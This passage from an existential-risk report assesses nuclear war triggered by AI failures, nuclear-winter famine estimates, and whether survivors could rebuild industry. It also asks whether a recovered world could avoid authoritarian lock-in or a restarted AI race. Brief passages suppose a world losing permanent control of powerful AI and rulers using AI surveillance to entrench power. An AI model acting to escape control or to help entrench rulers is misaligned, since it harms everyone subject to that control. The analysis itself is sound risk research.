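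There are no agreed definitions or limits for using AI in nuclear operations, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. In 2026 a group of Nobel laureates went further and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

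These promises are worth having because they rule out the simplest path to disaster, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They do much less to prevent a war that begins with an AI accident. In 1979 and 1983, the humans in the loop helped because they had independent evidence or good reason to doubt the computer. A leader with ten minutes to decide and only an AI's summary to go on would also be in the loop, but would have no independent evidence to check the summary against.

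### Nuclear winter

If the war became nuclear, most deaths might come from hunger in countries that were never bombed. A nuclear explosion over a city starts widespread fires that send up soot. Rain soon washes out the soot that stays low, but some may rise into the stratosphere, above the weather, where sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. There it can stay for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop, growing seasons shorten, and harvests fail.

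*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimated how food supplies would be affected by six nuclear wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. It combined climate results with models of major crops and ocean fish and with estimates for livestock. The smallest war, fought with 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would leave about 255 million people without food after two years. More than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the largest case, world calorie production would fall by about 90 per cent within roughly four years (Common Dreams, 2022). The researchers found that measures such as wasting less food would help only a little.

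The famine estimates count the people whom the remaining food could not keep alive if countries stopped trading it. They depend heavily on the amount of soot, which is itself the product of several uncertain quantities:

soot aloft = (weapons) × (area burned per weapon) × (fuel per unit of area) × (soot per unit of fuel) × (share reaching the stratosphere)

If each of the last four could be half or double its best estimate, the total could be anywhere from one-sixteenth of the central figure to 16 times that figure. The errors would probably partly cancel, but the range would still be wide.

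Scientists disagree about these quantities. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that most of the soot from a war between India and Pakistan would stay too low in the atmosphere to cool the planet for long. Alan Robock and his colleagues dispute that team's assumptions about the fires. The US Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Congress wanted it to cover everything from small regional exchanges to large wars between major powers.

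The committee found more uncertainty about the fires and their emissions, and about how ecosystems and human societies would respond, than about the other steps in the causal chain. It also warned that uncertainty accumulates along the chain, so an estimate of famine deaths is less certain than an estimate of cooling. The National Academies recommended that government agencies support projects to compare the competing models. The study did not cover radioactive fallout.

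How people respond could greatly change the death toll. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, has worked on foods that could make up for failed harvests. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes this work and calls for small field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions, because the evidence so far is thin. A country that had prepared might feed many people whom Xia and colleagues count as dead, but one that had lost its ports, fuel and government might feed fewer than they assume.

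The figure of 5 billion deaths therefore comes from a model that assumes a very large war and little adaptation, and is not a forecast. It is still plausible enough to take seriously, and even a tenth as many deaths would be the worst disaster in history.

### Billions of deaths and extinction

If 5.3 billion people died, nearly 3 billion would be left, about as many as were alive in 1960. The survivors would be spread unevenly. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their own people, although refugees and the loss of imports would make this harder. Killing the survivors too would take something far more thorough than a famine, and RAND found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

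Nuclear winter also fades as soot falls out of the stratosphere over years. Unlike mirror bacteria, soot does not grow back, and survivors would not have to clean it up before they could farm again. The war would end too, because armies run out of weapons, fuel and food, so the warring sides, which had taken the place of an AI adversary, would eventually stop making things worse.

On this evidence, a nuclear war started by an AI accident would probably not kill enough people to be existential. It could still become existential if the survivors of the famine never rebuilt, or if a victor made its rule permanent.

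The war would be more dangerous if the original failure had also done lasting harm. Suppose an AI released a pathogen and the affected country mistook the outbreak for a foreign attack. Governments would then bomb one another's laboratories and hospitals just when they most needed to share vaccines. Nuclear winter would weaken people who were already ill, and remote communities that had survived by isolating themselves might lose their harvests. Separate estimates for the pandemic and the war would omit these combined effects.

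### Whether the war counts as AI risk

People would make every important decision in such a war. They would decide whom to blame and whether to fire, and they would have built the weapons long before the AI existed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes this general view of the danger. If the people who make these decisions are responsible for the war, it might seem wrong to blame a software failure for billions of deaths.

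The same problem arises with the First World War. A Serbian nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, and within weeks the great powers were at war. Few people would hold the gunman responsible for the millions of deaths that followed, since governments chose to mobilise and fight. But the value of a better bodyguard would depend on whether the war would have happened without the assassination, which historians still debate.

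Responsibility and risk therefore need separate accounts. For risk, the useful quantity is the difference that AI failures make:

added risk = P(war, with AI failures) − P(war, without them)

Suppose the chance of nuclear war over some period is 2.5 per cent, including 1 percentage point from wars set off by AI failures. Suppose also that half of those wars would have started anyway because of some other incident. Without AI failures the chance of war would be 2 per cent, so AI failures add half a percentage point. Counting every war set off by an AI failure would double that figure, and leaving out every war in which humans made the decisions would reduce it to zero.

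This method counts the same deaths toward both the added risk from AI and the added risk from nuclear weapons, because getting rid of nuclear weapons would also have prevented every one of these wars. Both figures are correct, since each war needed both causes. But adding them together would count those deaths twice, so a table that listed "AI" and "nuclear war" as separate risks would have to put the overlap in one row or the other.

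For this report's question, a war should be attributed to an AI failure to the extent that it would not have happened without the failure. Each human decision between the failure and the war is a chance to stop, which makes the outcome less likely, but the probabilities of the four steps already include this. Discounting the war again because people chose it would count the chance that they stop twice.

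## Whether survivors could rebuild after a collapse

The worst nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled would leave nearly 3 billion people alive, many of them without working industry, trade or government. The disaster would not be existential if their descendants regained an advanced civilisation, however long that took. Survivors would have to get through the first years without deliveries of food and fuel, stay numerous enough not to die out, grow their own food, and then restore industry and science. The evidence that they could do this gets weaker with each step, because people lived without industry for nearly all of history but have industrialised from scratch only once.

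Luisa Rodriguez may have studied this question longer than anyone else, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, where she was then working. In a 2020 analysis, she defines a collapse as more than six months in which industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government produce little or nothing worldwide. She then asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation in three scenarios.

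| Scenario in Rodriguez | Killed at first | Left alive | Left after the following years | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no physical damage | 50% | 4 billion | 10 million to 100 million, if civilisation collapses at all | "exceedingly unlikely" |
| Nuclear war with nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "very unlikely" |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | tens of thousands | "fairly unlikely" |

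Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

### Surviving the first years

For a while, survivors could live on what they found in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. Lewis Dartnell, the scientist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, calls this the grace period. Rodriguez estimates that the supplies would last billions of people between several months and a year, and hundreds of millions of people perhaps a decade or more. A population of 800,000 would have enough of even the scarcest goods for 50 years, but some supplies would spoil well before then: petrol after about five years, diesel after about ten, and medicines after one to ten.

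Rodriguez assumes a ration of 2,100 calories a day and ignores livestock. For the war scenarios she assumes that 55 per cent of supplies are destroyed, because about that share of people live in countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. She calls the estimates very rough and her sources particularly poor. One commenter on her post pointed out that the world's billion cattle alone would add a lot of food.

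Rodriguez expects people to fight over the supplies until few enough remain for the supplies to feed them all. The survivors would also need skills that most people lack. In the nineteenth century, the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. But between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez thinks it very likely that more than 50 million of them could carry on without outside supplies. She also checked a popular survival handbook for what lost explorers had needed to know, and found almost all of it there.

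Commenters disagreed about whether the pandemic would cause a collapse. One argued that the surviving half of the population would need only half the food, and could work the better half of the farms, oil wells and power plants. Another replied that workers would stay at home if a disease were killing half the population, and that modern crops might yield less than traditional ones without fertiliser and pesticides. The answer affects how many billions would die, but on either view far more people would survive than the species needs to continue.

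### Keeping a viable population

A population can be too small to last, because relatives have children together and harmful genes spread. Rodriguez puts the smallest viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex. Wiblin and Harris (2021) give her figure as 300 in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Falling below the minimum raises the risk of extinction without making it certain. Rodriguez's example is the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have high rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

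In her worst scenario, 99.99 per cent of today's 8.2 billion people die, which leaves 820,000. If hunger, disease and fighting then killed 95 per cent of those, the remaining 41,000 would still be 41 times the upper estimate of the minimum. If that population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would pass 80 million after about 760 years. At 0.1 per cent, which is closer to the growth rate for most of pre-industrial history, it would take about 7,600 years.

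The total could be misleading, though, if the survivors never met. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. With only 41,000 people, the area would be 20 times larger, about the size of Taiwan. Roads, rivers and ruined cities would draw people to the same places, and Rodriguez thinks it extremely likely that some groups would grow well above the minimum. Fear of infection might keep them apart for a time, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a generation.

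Extinction is also less likely if survivors are in many separate groups, such as remote communities in a pandemic, provided that the groups' fates are independent. With 800 groups of 1,000 people, even a 99 per cent chance of failure for each group gives only about a 1-in-3,000 chance of extinction. With 80 groups of 10,000, the same failure rate gives a 45 per cent chance. Rodriguez thinks 90 per cent is the highest believable failure rate for groups of that size, which would lower the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

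But if there were a 5 per cent chance that a single cause would kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent, however many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that correlation between the groups' fates would raise the risk. Her main worries are that shocks such as droughts and epidemics might be more frequent or severe than she assumes, and that groups might deliberately avoid one another. If all the survivors ended up in one small region, such as part of Australia, a single shock could threaten everyone, but she considers that extremely unlikely. She says she spent only about an hour on whether scattered groups would find one another. Her conclusion that a few hundred thousand people could keep the species going is plausible if the disaster ends, but much less secure if it continues.

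### Restoring farming

Hunting and gathering could support only a small world population. Rodriguez uses a figure of about 10 million, though a commenter noted that one of her sources allows for 100 million. Subsistence farming might support up to 3 billion. Farming also frees people for other work. In a draft on whether a collapse could lead to permanent technological stagnation, Rodriguez estimates that one farm worker using the methods of Britain's agricultural revolution could support five other people. Survivors would need seed, simple tools, manure and other fertilisers, and some knowledge of crop rotation, none of which requires modern industry.

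If survivors forgot all of this, they would have to reinvent farming, and history suggests they could. After the last ice age ended some 11,700 years ago, people began farming independently in several parts of the world, within about 5,000 years of one another. The timing suggests that earlier people had mainly lacked a mild, stable climate.

Jehn (2024) looks at how long such changes take. For prehistory, Jehn relies on research by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to track populations over the past 30,000 years. More people leave more remains, so a dip in dated remains suggests a fall in population. Most falls lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered more frequent falls tended to recover faster. Jehn takes this as a warning for modern civilisation, which has had little practice at recovering.

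These recoveries are only indirect evidence. A village that loses half its people to drought does not have to rediscover farming, and populations that recovered are the most likely to have left remains. But the recoveries suggest that simple societies usually recover from population losses within centuries.

### Restoring industry and science

Large, complex societies have also arisen independently several times, including in China, Europe and the Americas. Jehn cites Wand and Hoyer, who analysed 23 regional histories and found that going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society typically took about 2,500 years. Jehn adds 2,000 years for the earlier move from foraging to farming and 500 for industrialisation, for a total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn assumes a good climate and no setbacks, but also that nothing useful is left over from the old world.

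Industrialisation is the hardest stage to assess, because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and other countries copied it. Some historians believe that ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close. In China, iron production rose sharply in the eleventh century and inventors built water-powered textile machines, but growth stalled when the dynasty fell. Others think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. Once Britain's methods had spread, no other country had the chance to industrialise independently, so its happening only once does not show that it was unlikely.

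Rodriguez handles this uncertainty by treating an industrial revolution as a random event that farming societies wait for. If the average wait is *T* years, the chance of having had one after *t* years is

P(industry by *t*) = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

Her best guess for *T* is 10,000 years, which gives a 63 per cent chance of industrialising within 10,000 years. Her pessimistic case is 90,000 years, which lowers that chance to about 10 per cent and implies that people were lucky to industrialise when they did.

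Survivors would not start from nothing, so she then guesses how much each thing they inherited would change the speed of recovery:

- physical goods and natural resources: 0.5 to 1.5 times
- knowledge from books and objects: 1.1 to 2 times
- faster population growth: 1.1 to 3 times
- surviving institutions and values: 5 to 10 times
- hostility to technology: 0.9 to 1 times

Multiplying the low figures gives a combined speed-up factor of about 3, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Rodriguez therefore estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic case. Most of the speed-up comes from her estimate for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that estimate, the combined factor would be about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could be slower than development was the first time.

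She puts the chance of recovering before some natural disaster wipes humanity out at 97 to 99.99 per cent. She assumes a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, based on how long the human genus has survived. But at one in 14,000 a year, a near-certain upper limit according to the research she cites, people would have only about a 9 per cent chance of lasting 33,000 years. A small, damaged population could also face a higher risk than its ancestors did, and no calculation of this kind accounts for obstacles to recovery that time would not remove.

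Rodriguez wrote this draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely. Her 97 per cent is therefore best read as reflecting one set of assumptions. Jehn is less confident than Rodriguez's figures suggest, and considers a return to pre-industrial levels likely but anything beyond that quite uncertain.

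### The case for expecting recovery

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from an enormous loss of life. The video channel A Happier World summarises his chapter on collapse. If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world population in 2500 BC. But the survivors would inherit modern machines, buildings and libraries, and some of them would probably be engineers, chemists or farmers. They could take the machines apart to learn how to build new ones. The summary concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries.

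The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90 per cent of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and some trains and water pumps were running, and within about a decade the population had returned to its earlier size. Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its ancient peak population. People rebuilt both cities, but Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and Rome on the rest of Italy.

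Haydn Belfield takes a similar view in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on the summary by A Happier World, he wrote that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but "can't be ruled out". He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.

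These assessments are not fully independent. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, MacAskill advised on it, and Rodriguez and Dartnell both contributed to MacAskill's book. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. MacAskill also makes an exception for a world that has used up its fossil fuels, the concern that Dartnell has examined most closely.

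### Industry without easy coal and oil

British industry grew on coal that lay near the surface, and people have since dug up much of the most accessible coal. A reply on the blog Existential Crunch argues that the easiest coal must be gone, because nobody would have mined the difficult coal first. Survivors might then lack the fuel to build the machines they would need to reach more fuel.

Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that this is a serious problem for oil but much less so for coal, because a lot of coal remains close to the surface in places such as China and Russia. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, an open pit that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could not match that output without enormous modern machines, but they would not need deep shafts to reach the coal. They would have to live near such a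 mine or be able to transport the coal, and each further decade of mining before the collapse would leave them less of it.

*Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015) concludes that rebuilding with no fossil fuels at all would be difficult. Electricity is the easier part, since medieval craftsmen could have built a windmill or waterwheel that turned a generator if they had known about magnets and copper wire. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines a society that runs on electric trains and trams, though even this society could not avoid combustion entirely. Solar panels would have to come later, because they need silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips. Mirrors are much simpler to make and could concentrate sunlight to boil water and drive a turbine.

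Smelting metal and making cement need intense heat, and sunlight and wind are poor sources of it. Charcoal is the main alternative. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* describes how Brazil already makes iron on an industrial scale with charcoal, mostly from fast-growing eucalyptus. Feliciano Bruzual, Matthews and Luchese de Moraes (2015), in *Technical and Economic Lessons from the Last Charcoal-Blast Furnaces in the World*, counted 172 charcoal blast furnaces in operation.

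The land available for growing wood limits how much charcoal survivors could make. Suppose a tonne of charcoal replaces a tonne of coal, making it takes four tonnes of dry wood, and a good plantation yields 15 tonnes of wood per hectare each year. Replacing the 50 million tonnes of coal that Britain used in 1850 would then take about 130,000 square kilometres of plantation, roughly the area of England. A crowded country could not spare that much land, but survivors in a nearly empty world could, and Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. Wood would become scarce again as the population grew, as it did near English towns in the sixteenth century.

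Metal is less of a worry, because using it does not destroy it. Dartnell notes that even badly rusted steel from a ruined skyscraper would be a rich ore a thousand years later. Survivors would have richer ores than their ancestors did, but worse fuels. Scarce fuel would probably delay industrialisation by centuries and keep it small at first, but it seems unlikely to prevent industrialisation forever so long as people can grow trees and dam rivers.

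### Books and lost skills

People do forget useful skills. Rodriguez describes islanders in Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and became trapped on their island. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete and did not recover the skill until 1824, even though Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Small populations are especially vulnerable. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a large population makes up for this because a few pupils surpass their teachers. A small population may have no such pupils, so the skill gets worse with each generation.

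The main reason to think survivors could recover lost knowledge is that they could learn it from books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Around 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in dry air. After the first atomic bomb test, the president of Harvard asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of civilisation's most important books. They dropped the plan partly because they expected enough libraries in university towns to survive.

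Even if books survived, people might not be able to use them. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that libraries may explain how people make things now, but give beginners no path from simple tools to advanced ones. He would like guides that set out the steps in order, and stores of tools that villagers could repair. Many skills, such as a surgeon's or a machinist's, are also hard to write down. Books would preserve the ideas that took longest to discover, such as the germ theory of disease, but survivors would have to relearn the practical skills by trial and error.

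A philanthropic fund once proposed "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild key technologies with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. Dartnell supports the idea but says a realistic drill would need thousands of people and last for years or even generations. A shorter exercise could still reveal missing steps in a manual for rebuilding, which would be more useful than another estimate of the odds of recovery.

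### A worse climate and no neighbours

Rodriguez became more worried after writing her draft, mainly because of extreme, long-lasting climate change. Farming began when the climate was unusually stable, and it might be much harder on a far hotter planet. Temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, so survivors could not wait for the planet to cool.

Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and the knowledge that farming is possible. They could also move to cooler regions, as RAND's researchers expected. A collapse would also end most industrial emissions, so the final temperature would depend partly on how long people had burned fossil fuels beforehand. These factors make survival likely, but they give less reason to think that harvests would be reliable enough to support cities, which is the least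 well answered of the doubts about recovery.

Another weakness of the evidence from past collapses is that they were all regional. According to A Happier World, no known collapse killed more than 20 per cent of the world's people. When one society fell, others preserved its crops, tools and ideas. Outside help can also make industrialisation much faster. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed, while the first industrial countries took centuries.

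A global collapse might leave no undamaged country to help. But people in several regions developed farming and complex societies without any advanced neighbour to copy, so those stages don't require help, though help speeds them up. A global disaster would also damage some regions less than others. After a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, for example, Australia and New Zealand might keep enough farming and industry to restart trade with places that had lost both. If even one region avoided collapse, the others' experience would be much closer to China's than to Britain's.

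### Repeated collapse

A civilisation could recover and then collapse again. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about rebuilding many times. Repeated collapse is a separate risk because a civilisation that is likely to recover each time could still eventually fail to.

Let *r* be the chance of recovering from any one collapse, and *s* the chance that a rebuilt civilisation becomes lastingly safe before it collapses again. If both stay the same each time, the chance of eventually reaching safety is

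*rs* / [1 − *r*(1 − *s*)].

If *r* is 95 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent, the result is about 90 per cent. If *s* is only 10 per cent, the result drops to about 66 per cent, even though each recovery is as likely as before.

The result is much worse if each cycle uses up something that the next one needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of recovery falls from 95 per cent to 80, then 50, then 20, then zero, while *s* stays at 10 per cent. The chance of ever reaching safety is then about 20 per cent. Surface coal, unlike scrap metal, would decline in this way, since each civilisation would burn some of what remained. Riris and colleagues found that populations recovered faster after frequent setbacks, which suggests that recovery may instead get easier, perhaps because people learn from each collapse. However, those populations were not using up a limited stock of coal.

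A later collapse should be attributed to the original AI disaster only to the extent that the disaster made the collapse more likely or harder to survive. If the rebuilt world destroyed itself in a war that would have happened anyway, the AI failure would have delayed the loss without causing it.

### After a collapse caused by AI

Nobody has observed a collapse caused by AI, and Rodriguez's scenarios do not include one, so we can only infer how it would differ from other collapses. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may help both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from it. If AI systems ran the power grid, the ports and the factories that make spare parts, a failure that spread through all of them would take away the tools for repairing the damage.

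Human skills might also have faded before the disaster. If one person in 10,000 could do some essential technical job, about 80 of 800,000 survivors could do it. If machines had done the job for two generations and only one person in a million still understood it, the expected number would be 0.8, with about a 45 per cent chance that no survivor understood it. A society that needed 20 skills this rare would lose nine on average. This would hardly affect subsistence farmers, who depend least on AI, so the damage would fall mainly on the industrial step. Survivors could relearn the skills from books, but perhaps not if the only up-to-date instructions had been in data centres that no longer had power.

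AI could also make recovery easier. Survivors could use a language model on a solar-powered laptop to learn how to build a kiln, then a furnace, then a generator, with instructions adapted to the materials at hand. This would supply much of the step-by-step guidance that Dartnell finds missing from libraries. The computers would probably fail within decades, but the need to save knowledge is greatest in the first generation, before its experts die. Survivors might refuse to trust the model, especially if they blamed AI for the collapse.

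Survivors might reject advanced technology altogether. Rodriguez finds it implausible that every group would do so for centuries, since any group that accepted useful machines would gain from them. Rejecting only AI would not prevent recovery, because people had industry and modern science long before they had AI.

Dangerous machines would eventually stop working if they needed electricity and spare parts from the industry that had collapsed, but dangerous organisms could remain for good. If mirror bacteria killed crops in open fields, survivors could not live on leftover food for a decade and then return to farming, which is what Rodriguez expects people to do after a nuclear winter. They would have to grow food in sealed, powered buildings, so they would need industry before they could farm, the reverse of the usual order of recovery. A community whose equipment broke down would have no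 simpler way of life to fall back on while it learned to make repairs.

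## Whether a recovered world would correct its course

A world that has regained its cities and factories could still be on a worse path than before the disaster. Rulers might have used the emergency to make themselves impossible to remove, or people's values and institutions might have changed for the worse. The rebuilt world might also restart the race to build powerful AI and this time lose control of it permanently. The recovery argument assumes that people would notice and fix such mistakes because no AI would permanently control them.

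### Why progress might not resume

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) argued against the view that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its prospects almost unchanged. Some people who worry about the very long-term future hold this view, so they concentrate on preventing extinction. Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Carlsmith later wrote his report.

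For nearly every hazard Beckstead knew of, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people is far more likely than one that kills everyone. If the smaller catastrophe is 20 times as likely, a 5 per cent chance of never fully recovering from it makes the two equally important for the long-term future. Beckstead gave no figure for that chance, but guessed that full recovery was significantly more likely than not. He thought AI might be an exception because extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

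His main reason for doubt was that nobody understands why science, wealth and political freedom have advanced so quickly in the last few centuries. He compared humanity to a sapling whose caretaker knows little about trees. If the sapling lost 40 per cent of its branches, the caretaker could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood. The worst disasters since the rapid progress began, the two world wars and the 1918 flu, each killed less than about 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it struck before that progress began, so it provides little evidence about whether a catastrophe could end it.

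The historians Beckstead consulted disagreed. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought that advanced technology depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, in which people valued experiments and questioned authority. If Mokyr is right, survivors with plenty of books could still stall because they had lost the scientific habits that made the books possible. The same doubt applies to Rodriguez's estimates of how quickly survivors would rebuild, since most of her speed-up came from institutions and values that she assumed would survive.

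Beckstead had a similar worry about democracy, religious tolerance and the abolition of slavery, which also developed largely in recent centuries. A catastrophe that hit open societies hardest would leave authoritarian ones relatively stronger. If culture keeps becoming more global, one harsh set of values could spread everywhere and leave no society with different values to learn from.

Values can also recover quickly. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies soon after 1945, though brutal governments had recently ruled both. But the countries that had defeated them supervised the change and helped pay for it, and after a global disaster there might be no outsiders to do this.

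### Rulers who keep their emergency powers

After a disaster, governments would have to ration food, direct workers and restrict travel, and most survivors would probably want them to. Some governments give such powers back. Britain put off its general election during the Second World War, then held one in July 1945, and the voters removed Winston Churchill. Hitler's government, by contrast, used a fire at the German parliament in February 1933 to suspend civil liberties and never restored them. The British emergency was far greater than the German one, so the size of a disaster is a poor guide to whether rulers will exploit it. Their intentions and the strength of the institutions around them matter more.

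A bad government is an existential problem only if it lasts. A regime with a 20 per cent chance of falling in any decade has about a one in ten chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. Lock-in, in which later people cannot change the state of the world, would require the chance of falling to drop close to zero and stay there.

Regimes usually fall because a foreign enemy defeats them, because a ruler dies and the successors quarrel, or because soldiers and officials stop obeying. A global disaster could leave one government without serious foreign rivals. AI could make the other two causes less likely, since software can apply a dead ruler's instructions indefinitely, and automated surveillance and weapons need fewer people willing to follow orders. Beckstead warned that an authoritarian regime could take root while civilisation was weak and then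 use advanced technology to make its power permanent.

This danger may be greater after a moderate disaster than after a complete collapse. Without power stations or chip factories, rulers would have to rely on human soldiers, so until industry returned their regimes would probably be as likely to fall as those of the past. If the data centres still worked, rulers would have both the emergency and the technology. A disaster that humanity is more likely to survive and rebuild from could therefore leave it less likely to correct its course.

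Even a ban on dangerous AI could help rulers entrench themselves. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines ways humanity might survive AI. In one, leaders ban further AI development because it would upset an order that favours them. To protect humanity, such a ban would have to last thousands of years, and its most radical form would outlaw programming languages. A government able to enforce that would have enormous power over its people, and a world that permanently gave up computing would lose much of its potential.

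### A disaster as a risk factor

Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, from *The Precipice*, helps measure these dangers. A risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, as smoking raises the chance of death from several diseases. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He put existential risk this century at about one in six and thought that eliminating such wars might remove up to a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points.

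An AI disaster from which people recovered would be a risk factor if it made a later catastrophe more likely. Its contribution is

added risk = P(disaster) × [P(later catastrophe, after the disaster) − P(later catastrophe, without it)],

where "catastrophe" means an existential one. Suppose the disaster has a 3 per cent chance of happening and raises the later risk from one in six to one in four. It then adds a quarter of a percentage point to the total.

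The difference in brackets can also be negative. If people learned so much from the disaster that the later risk fell to one in ten, the disaster would have made humanity's long-term future safer, despite the terrible harm it caused. Beckstead considered this possibility and judged the harmful effects more important, though he admitted that he could not fully justify that judgement.

He rejected the argument that a catastrophe might delay industry more than it delayed moral and scientific progress, so that people would be wiser when they next faced a dangerous technology. He replied that it is hard to prepare for such a technology decades ahead, and that the character of the people and institutions in charge matters more. He thought advanced AI would be more likely to have the wrong values if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian government in a violent world.

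### Restarting the AI race

Survivors might not ban AI even if they knew it had caused the disaster. *AI Survival Stories* gives three reasons why bans are difficult: people disagree about the danger, AI is very useful, and no country or company wants to stop while its rivals continue. A disaster could settle the disagreement. But a ruined country would need AI more than a prosperous one does, and weak governments would find it harder to check whether their rivals were obeying a ban.

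The paper suggests that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if no small change to the system could have prevented it. Small accidents are common but easy to dismiss, and very large ones are rare and may leave too few people to act. A war set off by an AI failure would be large, but the AI's role would not be clear, since the survivors might remember the war mainly as an attack by another country.

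People also tolerate a great deal of harm from useful things. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and car accidents more than 1 million, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, yet governments have not banned cars or most sources of the pollution. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 did end passenger airship travel, but aeroplanes were already replacing airships. No accident that the paper cites as an example of learning has shaped a technology for anywhere near a thousand years.

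A later race would be less dangerous if rivals could negotiate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* considers how catastrophes could help or harm later cooperation, and concludes that preventing catastrophes is less useful than directly building institutions through which rivals could compromise over advanced AI. The two aims overlap, though, because a catastrophe could destroy those institutions.

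### What changed after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The nuclear industry offers some of the best evidence that people learn from technological accidents. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape, but the instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped.

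The accident led to sweeping reforms, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The NRC strengthened its requirements for equipment and operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and required operators to report significant events immediately. Plants now practise their emergency plans several times a year. The industry also set up an institute to police its own standards. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* finds that the accident changed the focus of federal law and regulation between 1979 and 1985 and encouraged increasingly strict safety standards.

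The United States kept using nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's undamaged reactor returned to service in 1985 and ran until 2019. *AI Survival Stories* says that no American plant has been built from scratch since the accident, but two entirely new reactors started up at the existing Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before 1979 as costs rose, so the accident was only one reason for the long pause.

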